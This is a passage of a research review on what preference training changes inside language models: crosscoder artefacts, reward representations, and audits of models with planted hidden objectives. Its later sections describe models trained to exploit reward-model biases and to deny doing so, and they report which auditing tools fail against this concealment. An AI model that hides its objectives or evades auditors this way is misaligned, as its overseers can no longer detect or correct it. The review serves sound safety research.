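so 0.5 means equal lengths and 1 means that the feature exists only in the trained model.

Some "new" features are artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), and a small calculation explains how it can happen. To keep few features active, early crosscoders paid a penalty proportional to the feature's value times the length of its directions. Take a feature with value 1 whose true direction in one model has length b. The crosscoder picks a length x that minimises

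(b − x)² + λx

and the best choice is x = b − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.4, every direction loses 0.2 of its length. Suppose a concept has length 1.0 in the trained model and 0.2 in the base model. The crosscoder learns 0.8 and 0, so ρ is 1 and the concept appears to be new, although the base model had it all along and the true ρ is 0.83. A crosscoder may also learn the same concept twice, once for each model, and so report one deletion and one addition where training changed very little.

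Researchers can check whether a direction that seems new after chat training also helps explain the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues developed such a test and recommended crosscoders that directly limit the number of active features instead of penalising vector length. Some differences between the models remained after these corrections, including features that chat training had introduced and that were tied to template tokens, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

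The six-algorithm study fixed the number of active features and forced 6% of them to be shared, partly to avoid features that falsely appear new. In its crosscoders, all six algorithms kept most of the starting model's features. DPO rotated more of the shared ones, ORPO weakened many of them, and KTO shared many while adding some that seemed new. The researchers use these patterns to explain the probe results, but they didn't change any feature and measure the effect, and they acknowledge that their evidence is diagnostic, not causal. A rotated feature could work as well as before if later layers adapted to its new direction.

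### Removing an ability or bypassing it

DPO can make a language model less toxic without removing its ability to produce toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers found neurons in the feed-forward blocks of a medium-sized GPT-2 whose output makes toxic words more likely, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. The weights of those neurons hardly changed, but activations elsewhere shifted so that the neurons fired less. When the researchers amplified the neurons again, the toxic output returned.

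*Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), a later paper by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, disputed this mechanism. It attributed only about a third of the fall in toxicity to reduced activity in the toxic neurons. The rest came from small changes across many other neurons, some of which pushed towards toxicity and partly cancelled the others. This weakens the view that DPO works by turning off a few neurons. It doesn't show that DPO erased anything, and the experiment that restored the toxic output still stands for that model. How far that result applies to larger models or other behaviours is an open question.

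We can't tell from the weights alone whether preference training bypasses an ability or destroys it. Balashov's finding that most weights stay the same is consistent with a bypass, but a small change in the right place could also destroy an ability. In Tigges's demonstration, ten of the twelve layers could not change, so anything the base model had stored there was bound to survive. The best evidence for a bypass is an intervention that brings the old behaviour back without retraining the model on it.

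Some reviews go further than the evidence. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, writes that RLHF mainly affects components for starting a response and for style, and leaves the circuits for knowledge and reasoning largely unchanged. The review cites Tigges et al. (2023), *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, for this claim, but that paper is about how language models represent positive and negative feeling, not how RLHF changes them. Tigges's GPT-2 demonstration does compare a model before and after RLHF, but it uses only one prompt, about a film, and doesn't test knowledge or reasoning. Naseem's claim may be true, but neither work establishes it.

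### Where the studies disagree

Tigges found the change in the last two layers of the network, Chaudhury in the middle and Balashov everywhere. Differences in method explain most of this disagreement. Tigges's training could change only the last two layers. Balashov counted weights, and changes scattered over all layers can still have their clearest effect on activations at one depth. In the six-algorithm study, probes worked best in the early-middle or late-middle layers depending on the model, so architecture also has some effect. Chaudhury tested only one pair of models, with a doubtful measure, so there is little reason to expect the change to peak at the same relative depth in other models.

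The disagreement about DPO is harder to explain. Zhang, Hao and colleagues found that DPO changed a network less than PPO and GRPO did. In the six-algorithm study, DPO was among the more disruptive methods for Llama and Qwen, while PPO changed the activations little. The studies used different models, tasks, training methods and measurements. Edge strengths could stay the same on average while features rotate, so both results could be correct. But Zhang, Hao and colleagues tested only one DPO model, and the six-algorithm study's results for DPO varied between model families, so neither study supports a general claim about what DPO does inside a network.

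An experiment could separate these explanations by training one base model with DPO and with GRPO on the same prompts, updating all the weights and repeating each run with several seeds. Researchers could take every measurement on the same networks, using 32-bit weights, and patch activations in both directions. If two DPO runs with different seeds differed from each other as much as they differed from the GRPO runs, the choice of algorithm would explain little. Even a clear difference between the algorithms would not show whether the trained network represents the reward itself. Some researchers call such a representation a learned feedback pattern.

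## Whether a trained model represents the reward it was trained on

Reinforcement learning can raise a policy's reward without the network representing that reward, because a policy can score well just by repeating the kinds of behavior that training reinforced. The claim that a policy "has learned its reward" can therefore mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
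|---|---|
| The policy behaves as if it valued the reward | Its answers to new prompts earn more reward than the base model's |
| Its activations allow the reward to be predicted | A probe predicts the reward of unseen texts, and does so better than the same probe on the base model |
| It computes an estimate of the reward | Something in the activations follows the reward even when the reward and its usual companions, such as cheerful wording, come apart |
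| It uses the estimate to choose its words | Raising or lowering the estimate changes which words the policy picks, and equally large changes in other directions don't |

A policy that was rewarded for cheerful film reviews and now writes them behaves as if it valued the reward. A probe could probably predict the reward from the policy's activations, but it may have been able to do so from the base model's activations too, since the mood of a review helps to predict its next word. The policy might never compute how much reward a sentence would earn, and even if it did, the estimate might not affect what it writes.

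### A pilot with a table of word values

In *Interpreting Reward Models in RLHF-Tuned Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made the problem easier by using a reward they could look up. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train three small Pythia models (70, 160 and 410 million parameters) to continue film reviews. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings, divided by 5 and capped at ±10.

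They examined the five feed-forward blocks whose weights had changed most. For each block, they trained two sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the base model and two on the trained one, and kept the features that both sizes found. GPT-4 described these features. The researchers looked up the words of each description in the VADER list and added up the words' absolute values. The total rose from 58.1 in the base model to 90.9 in the trained one for the smallest Pythia, from 43.4 to 68.1 for the middle one, and from 58.5 to 80.6 for the largest.

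These totals are a crude measure. They use absolute values, so a feature for disgust counts as much as a feature for delight, and a higher total can't show that the model learned which words gain reward and which lose it. The totals also depend on GPT-4's choice of words and on which features each autoencoder happened to learn. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues add in a forum post about the pilot that 150 features may not be a representative sample.

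In another run, a sentiment classifier provided the reward. Of 50 features in the trained model, 21 had descriptions mentioning opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the base model. The researchers thought even 13 was implausibly high for a general language model and blamed their method, which had collected activations only from film reviews. They concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the model had internalised its reward.

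### Learned feedback patterns

The same group's follow-up, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), introduced the term "learned feedback pattern" for a difference in activations that results from training and makes the model's outputs do better under the training loss. By this definition, every successfully trained policy has such patterns, whether or not it computes anything like a reward. The paper tries to measure how closely the patterns match the feedback.

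The researchers trained models for three tasks. For sentiment, they again used PPO with the VADER reward, on two Pythia models and GPT-Neo 125M. For helpfulness and toxicity, they used DPO on the same three models and Gemma 2B. The helpfulness data was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and the toxicity data labeled the more toxic answer as preferred. In each trained model, the researchers again chose the five feed-forward blocks that had changed most, passed their activations through sparse autoencoders, and joined the outputs into one list of numbers as the probe's input.

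The probe also needs labels to learn from, and these come from sets of three contrasting texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". For each set, the researchers measure how far the activations for the positive and the negative word lie from those for the neutral word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each activation has only two entries:

| Word | Activation | Distance from "okay" | Label |
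|---|---|---|---|
| okay | (1, 1) | | |
| great | (4, 5) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | +5 |
| awful | (1, −1) | √(0² + 2²) = 2 | −2 |

A distance is never negative, so the researchers add the minus sign themselves, knowing that "awful" is the negative word. If they had swapped "great" and "awful", the labels would have been −5 and +2, and the probe could have learned those just as well. The researchers then rescale the labels to the range of the reward and train a linear regression to predict them from the activations. They use the reward itself only at the end, when they compare the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings.

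For helpfulness and toxicity, the contrasting texts were rewrites of HH-RLHF conversations, based on Llama 3 8B's grades for toxicity, danger and bias. The researchers averaged the distances over all tokens, and the probe only had to classify each text as positive or negative. In the table of results, Kendall's tau compares the probe's ranking of words with VADER's.

| Model | Sentiment: tau (p-value) | Sentiment: correct sign, positive / negative words | Helpfulness: accuracy | Toxicity: accuracy |
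|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.042 (0.26) | 81.4% / 92.2% | 99.92% | 99.88% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.093 (0.014) | 82.4% / 90.6% | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.023 (0.48) | 76.4% / 84.2% | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Gemma 2B | not tested | not tested | 99.97% | 99.88% |
| Regression with random weights | −0.037 (0.55) | | | |

For Pythia 160M, the tau of 0.093 means that the probe puts only about 55% of word pairs in the same order as VADER, though the paper calls this a high correlation. The other two models' correlations could easily be due to chance.

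The correlations are also inconsistent with the sign accuracies. Judging by the p-values, the correlation for Pythia 160M used about 300 words, about 130 of them negative. A probe that gets the sign right for 82% of positive words and 91% of negative ones should reach a tau of about 0.35, even if it orders words of the same sign at random. The two results probably come from different words or different predictions.

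### Reward or sentiment?

A probe could reach near-perfect accuracy on the DPO tasks by detecting toxicity, without any information about reward, because it only has to tell a toxic rewrite from a harmless one. The toxicity task uses the same kind of contrast with the labels swapped, so a toxicity detector would succeed there too. The accuracies are indeed almost identical for models trained towards opposite goals.

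The sentiment task has the same weakness, since its reward is a sum of sentiment ratings. A probe could predict part of that reward from any language model that represents the difference between praise and complaint. The obvious control is to train the same probe on the base model, but the paper doesn't report one. Its only baseline is a regression with random weights, which shows that a trained probe beats an untrained one. The 2023 pilot compared trained models with their base models, but it used GPT-4's descriptions instead of a probe.

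An error by the probe could mean that the model learned the wrong value or that the probe failed to read the right one. In GPT-Neo 125M, for example, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, while VADER gives 2.7. Marks and colleagues treat such gaps as a measure of how far the model's learned pattern diverges from the feedback. They found smaller errors for words that the trained model produced more often, and they take this as a sign that it hadn't learned the rarer words. But a base model may also represent common words more clearly, so this finding needs the missing control too.

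In their one intervention, the researchers had GPT-4 pick out the autoencoder features that seemed relevant to the sentiment task, set these to zero, and measured the average reward of 1,000 completions. The average fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia 70M and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia 160M, but stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo. This is weak evidence that the features help the model earn reward. The chosen features were two to five times as active as the average feature on strongly positive inputs, and the paper doesn't report what happens after removing other, equally active features. A feature can also help a model write cheerful text without estimating the text's reward.

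Rewarding words according to a table of random values would separate reward from sentiment. If "lamp" earned 3 points and "delightful" lost 2, there would be no reason to expect the base model to represent those values. If a probe could then predict them on held-out sentences from the trained model's activations, but not from the base model's, that would show that the model had learned them during training.

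### An internal estimate of success

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) ran a similar experiment in *The Value Axis*. They first looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the next paragraph the player wrote after discovering the criterion, and subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average activation after it. The resulting direction, the value axis, also distinguished text before and after the criterion was met for 25 criteria not used to build it, with an AUC above 0.95.

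They then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over other words in a list. Before training, the preferred word had the highest value in 21% of trials, which is about chance. Afterwards it did so in 36.2%. The change carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word, where it was about 25 times as large as for words the model had not learned to prefer. General sentiment can't easily explain this, since a word like "grapefruit" has no particular association with success before training. But some other word still had the highest value in nearly two thirds of trials after training, so the axis is a very incomplete record of what training rewarded.

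Adding the direction to the model's activations, which researchers call steering, also changed its behaviour. On mathematics problems, steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that its answer would be correct and less likely to change course. It also became less likely to say "yes" when asked whether its answer would be incorrect, so the direction doesn't simply promote agreement. On programming problems, steering towards higher value led to fewer comments, and asking a DPO-trained model to use its preferred word in the code had a similar effect.

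However, when Jiang and colleagues used steering to raise the value of one word in the user's list, the model did not pick that word more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not the desirability of a word. The model seems to use the estimate to decide whether to persist, not to choose words for the reward they would bring. The results come from one model, and they did not test whether the axis arises in pretraining or later. They also cite 2026 work by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who found that reinforcement learning recruits a "functional welfare axis" with similar steering effects.

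### Steering a model's choices

Stronger evidence that models use a representation of value when choosing comes from a study that doesn't involve a training reward. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and calculated from the choices how much each model favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these values from the activations. On unseen tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the values at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, which mainly represents what a task is about, did worse.

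The probe also tracked changes in the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues wrote harmless versions of 500 harmful tasks and compared the probe's scores for each version. When Gemma had no special instructions, the probe scored the harmless tasks 4.52 points higher on average. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, it scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The probe on the embedding model scored the harmless tasks higher both times, so the subject of the task can't explain the reversal.

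Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. As they went from strong subtraction to strong addition, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of equal size had no effect. The same kind of steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe had predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the probe's direction, though another kind of intervention might still work on Qwen. They also found several unrelated directions that predicted the preferences, so the probe's direction is not the only candidate.

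This is good evidence that Gemma uses something like an evaluation when it chooses. It doesn't show that the evaluation is the reward Gemma was trained on, because the probe's labels came from the model's own choices. The direction might also represent something broader, such as good versus bad. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) built an axis from 80 words that a model classified as positive or negative. According to Gilg and colleagues, steering along this axis changed judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

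*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compared a similar direction for positive and negative feeling with three neutral directions of the same size (indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow). In five models, the feeling direction changed choices most. But in three models, steering visits by a character called Maya had about as large an effect as steering the model's own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. A private record of the model's own reward should presumably respond more to the model's own visits, so the direction looks more like general positivity.

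### Neurons that predict a correct answer

Researchers can compute verifiable rewards exactly. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They trained a probe to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be correct. The probe could do this using less than 1% of the entries in a layer's activation, which they call value neurons.

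The probe's predictions may partly reflect how hard a question looks. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, a Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. Value neurons also appeared in general models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so they may not come from this kind of training.

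Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing random neurons left it between 73.4% and 77.0%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall hardly changed, but those tests covered only layer 2, where MATH500 accuracy had fallen least.

The experiment shows that the model needs these neurons to solve the problems, but not that it uses them as an estimate of success. Removing any essential part of a calculation would also ruin the answer. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with entries with unusually large activations. A more specific test would raise or lower the estimate slightly and check whether the model persists or changes course, as Jiang and colleagues did with their axis.

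### Reading a reward from ordinary outputs

Xu and colleagues motivate their search with a formula from reinforcement learning. For an ideal policy that balances reward against randomness,

log π(a|s) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / τ

Here s is the text so far and a is a possible next token. Q(s, a) is the value of choosing that token and continuing well, V(s) is the value of the text so far, and τ sets the amount of randomness. Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities could then calculate how much better one token is than another, without a probe or a reward model.

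As with Bradley-Terry scores, adding the same amount to every token's value doesn't change the probabilities, so the outputs don't show whether the model is in a good or bad position.

The formula also holds for any probabilities, even those of an untrained network, if we set Q to τ log π and V to zero. It therefore shows that we can describe every language model as maximising some reward, but not that the network computes one. Xu and colleagues present the argument as motivation, not proof. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same connection between probabilities and values. They add to ordinary next-word training a term that makes successive value estimates consistent, and extract rewards from the result.

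Xu and colleagues tested how useful such a reading is. A model solving MATH500 problems wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and a scoring method picked one. Scoring by the trained model's log probability minus the base model's, which is DPO's implicit reward without its scale, led to 63.5% correct answers on average over three models, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. A probe on the model's activations, trained to predict how much each paragraph had changed the chance of success, gave 72.3%. The poor result for the implicit reward does not refute the formula, because the trained models are not the ideal policies it describes. But for these models, the activations were more useful for choosing paragraphs than the output probabilities.

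### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats an RLHF-trained model's answers as expert demonstrations and uses a maximum-margin method, which looks for a reward that scores those answers above the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. The paper reports that the recovered rewards agree closely with human judgements, but a reward different from the one used in training could also agree with them.

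*IR³* compares the trained policy with its base model instead. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained policy and several from the base model, and trains a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer. The network gives each answer a score R and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(answer i came from the trained policy) = exp(R_i) / ( exp(R_1) + exp(R_2) + … )

If the trained policy's answer scores 2 and three base-model answers each score 0, the network assigns a 71% probability to the trained policy's answer. Training raises this probability over many prompts, and the scores become the estimate of the reward. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, this estimate comes from a separate network that can score a text without running the policy.

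*IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy. These rewards can differ in scale, for example, because under a KL penalty the best policy depends only on the reward divided by the penalty coefficient β, so doubling both leaves that policy unchanged. If training multiplied the probability of answer A relative to answer B by 40, the reward gap between them is 0.37 for β = 0.1 and 0.74 for β = 0.2, and we can't tell from the answers alone which β the developers used.

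Rewards for single tokens are even less certain. One reward function might give a point for "very" and nothing for "good", while another gives the point to "good" instead when it follows "very". If "very" is always followed by "good", every complete answer gets the same total under both.

More data from the same policy may not help either. If the trained policy's answers are both longer and more polite than the base model's, a reward for length and a reward for politeness can explain them equally well. Neither model's answers show how the reward scores texts that both models almost never write, and these texts often matter for reward hacking. Stopping training early adds another error, because the method assumes that the reward favoured the policy's partly trained behaviour.

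Recovering a reward in this way is evidence only that the policy behaves as if it valued something. The method would find the same reward for a policy that computes an estimate of that reward and for a lookup table with the same answer probabilities. Checking which of several candidate rewards is right requires knowing the true reward, and outsiders rarely know it unless they trained the model themselves.

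## Tests on models with a known planted bias

Nobody has a complete list of the biases in an ordinary reward model or policy, so we can't count the ones a method misses. *RewardExplainer*, for example, found six types of bias in RM-Mistral-7B, but the model may have more. Researchers who plant biases in a model can keep the list secret, have other people search for the biases, and compare the findings with the list.

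### An objective built from 52 biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a Claude Haiku model on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The researchers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

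This second stage left out five of the biases. A model that adds chocolate to every recipe may have picked up the habit from its training examples. If it also exploits a bias that appeared only in the documents, it has more likely learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of auditing methods. People can therefore sometimes uncover a hidden objective of this kind. But four teams are too few to rank the methods they used, and nobody who has learned the objective can repeat the test.

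### The open-weight replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. They used the same documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers with instructions to exploit reward-model biases and two without those instructions. A language model then listed the biases that could apply to each answer and those it exploited, and the answer's score was the number of biases that appeared on both lists. DPO trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. A final round of DPO trained the model to conceal its objective, using pairs in which one answer confessed and the other didn't.

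This replication tests how well auditors can find biases that a policy exploits. Finding them in the reward model is a different task, and the replication has no neural reward model, so there is no reward direction to inspect.

DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. Supervised finetuning on the high-scoring answers alone increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones. In a stricter test, a news article in the prompt described a bias that was new to the model. The Llama model exploited such biases only slightly more when the article attributed them to a reward model than when it attributed them to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the Haiku model, the same difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model has clearly learned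 to exploit the biases in its documents, but there is little evidence that it has learned to exploit reward model biases in general.

Before the model was trained to conceal its objective, an automated interviewer often got it to confess. After that training, the interviewer obtained almost no confessions, even when it was given the secret or could write the first words of the model's reply. Two other techniques avoid the assistant role by having the model write the user's next message or continue a third-person text about "the assistant". With the Haiku model, 1.2% and 11.4% of the samples, respectively, revealed something about reward-model biases. With the Llama model, both rates were close to zero after the final round of training, so the success of a questioning technique can depend on how the developers trained the concealment.

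Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also tried a published SAE for the original Llama model, whereas Anthropic's audit had used one trained on the synthetic documents, which an outside auditor would rarely have. They ranked the published SAE's features by total activation on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film, urging the user to vote or adding needless decimals. It also responded to the documents that describe the biases.

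This is promising, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have passed over it. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. They also don't report testing whether suppressing it reduces the exploitation.

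A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, found features that distinguish the two kinds of reply in separate releases of the data. The difference disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations instead of only the assistant's replies, and some of the features reflected language patterns that the original Llama already had.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with a language model, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. Its 56 Llama models cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Only a few of these behaviours resemble reward-model biases.

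The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by finetuning on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised finetuning or KTO, which gave four versions of each behaviour. In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on conversations, the rates were about 9% and 1%.

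The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the model, can use one additional tool, and then makes ten guesses about the planted bias. Another language model judges whether any guess is right. Allowing ten guesses is lenient, since "flatters the user" would be a sensible guess for many chatbots. Each average in the table covers all 56 models, with 16 runs per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
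|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

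The three best tools only send and receive text. The helper matters because the auditor rarely used the same tools well by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it.

Five tools read or changed activations: SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On models trained on documents and then finetuned not to confess, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, they made hardly any difference. On the KTO models, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

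Honesty steering lowers these averages. In the group where the internal tools helped, it scored 11 points below ordinary chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, still far below the 86.6% that text completion with a helper achieved on the same models.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the internal tools. Some of them read activations only on 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour, whereas the auditor could give the helper model hints about what to look for. None of the internal tools compared the trained model with the original Llama. The auditor also had trouble interpreting the tools' output. In a model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

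Which tools helped depended on the behaviour. For one version of a model that argues against AI regulation, the auditor's success rate rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 with SAE features, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with either of two helper-based tools. Another model praises Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the auditor find this behaviour, but when the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

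The ranking of tools changes with the training method. The average success rate over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, with supervised finetuning to discourage confession. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which were trained on conversations, with KTO. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that works on one model may therefore fail on another with the same planted behaviour.

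Auditors may miss some planted behaviours because the behaviours are weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues used a less strict test and found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original Llama did.

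### Is planted behaviour easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that researchers plant a behaviour with a short, narrow round of training, whereas natural biases emerge from large and varied datasets. Narrow training may leave traces in a model that ordinary training doesn't.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence that activation differences can reveal what a model was finetuned on. They fed 10,000 web texts unrelated to the finetuning to a finetuned model and its original, and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. They translated this average into words, and also added it to the finetuned model's activations as it wrote. A model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary".

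They gave these results to an auditor based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 finetuned models. The auditor identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them with at most five questions. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39% with up to 50 questions. Reading activations clearly helped, but this method needs the original model for comparison, which AuditBench's tools did not use.

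However, the win may be largely due to the artificial training. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from two of three models, the models' predictions got worse on the finetuning data but better on ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data weakened the trace. With equal amounts of finetuning data and web text, the auditor could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. In one small Llama model, mixing also weakened the planted false beliefs, so building a realistic test may take some trial and error.

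AuditBench's results are consistent with this. Its conversation-trained models, which learned from equal numbers of demonstrations and ordinary chats, were harder to audit than its document-trained models. The two groups' training data also differ in format, so mixing in ordinary chats may not be the reason.

Auditing methods have also found behaviour nobody planted. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, such as the "spiritual bliss" state, in which two copies of the model often begin to express bliss if they talk for long enough. We can't calculate the agent's success rate on unplanted behaviours because we don't know how many there are.

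Planted behaviour is also harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained these models to deny their objectives. A policy that opens its replies with "Okay" because of a reward-model bias has no such training. A planted test therefore exaggerates some difficulties and understates others, so it is most useful for comparing methods on the same models and is a poor guide to how many natural biases a method would catch.

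### Predicting what a policy will sacrifice

Finding a bias in a reward model doesn't tell us whether a policy will exploit it. In his paper on the *reward-lens* library, Nadaf reports that attribution and patching results disagreed, and he proposes a stricter test. Researchers would train a reward model while deliberately leaving one quality, such as factual accuracy, out of the evaluation. They would then analyze the finished reward model to predict which quality a policy will neglect. Finally, they would train a policy with PPO and check whether that quality declines.

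The prediction would come from a "distortion index", based on Wang and Huang's theory in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). The first step is to list the qualities that matter for a task and estimate how much people care about each. The second is to measure how strongly each quality affects the reward model's score, using gradients or small changes to the text. The index compares each quality's effect on the score with how much people care about it. If people care mostly about accuracy but the score responds mostly to tone, the policy should put too much effort into tone and too little into accuracy.

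Nadaf's software calculates a slightly different index, which measures how poorly a set of test questions covers each quality. A high value therefore means that the policy may neglect the quality, whereas in Wang and Huang's procedure a high value predicts that the policy will overinvest in it. Researchers would need to choose one definition before training the policy, or they could claim success whether the quality increased or decreased.

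A single correct prediction would be weak evidence, because a random guess among five qualities is right 20% of the time. If researchers repeated the experiment with three reward models, the chance of guessing right all three times would be 0.8%. Even three correct predictions would mainly show that the index can detect a deliberate gap. Predicting which quality declines when nobody has removed anything would be more useful and more difficult.

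Nadaf had not run the test when he published the proposal in April 2026. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict a related outcome, when detectable reward hacking will begin in a planned training run, using earlier, usually cheaper runs on the same prompts rather than the reward model's internals. It also shows why Nadaf's test could fail even with a good index. With the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the order of the training material or the number of sampled answers led to markedly different patterns of hacking. A prediction based on the reward model alone doesn't account for these changes, so researchers should check it under several training settings.

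### Removing a bias before training the policy

Nadaf's second proposal is to train a policy on the score from the edited w_r and check whether the policy still acquires the unwanted property. He had not run this experiment either. *HARVE* had shown that such edits improve a reward model's choices between existing answers, but a policy writes new answers and might find another way to exploit the score.

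*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., September 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the proposal. Three of the five researchers also worked on *HARVE*. The method starts from a list of properties such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and trains an SAE-like network in which one feature must track each property. For each property, it calculates the direction in which the activation tends to move when the feature changes, then edits w_r along that direction as *HARVE* does. For a new dataset, it chooses which edits to combine without using any preference labels.

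On a test where style and quality conflict, the edits raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%. The researchers then trained two small policies with GRPO, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the policies' answers for quality (from 1 to 10), unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
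|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

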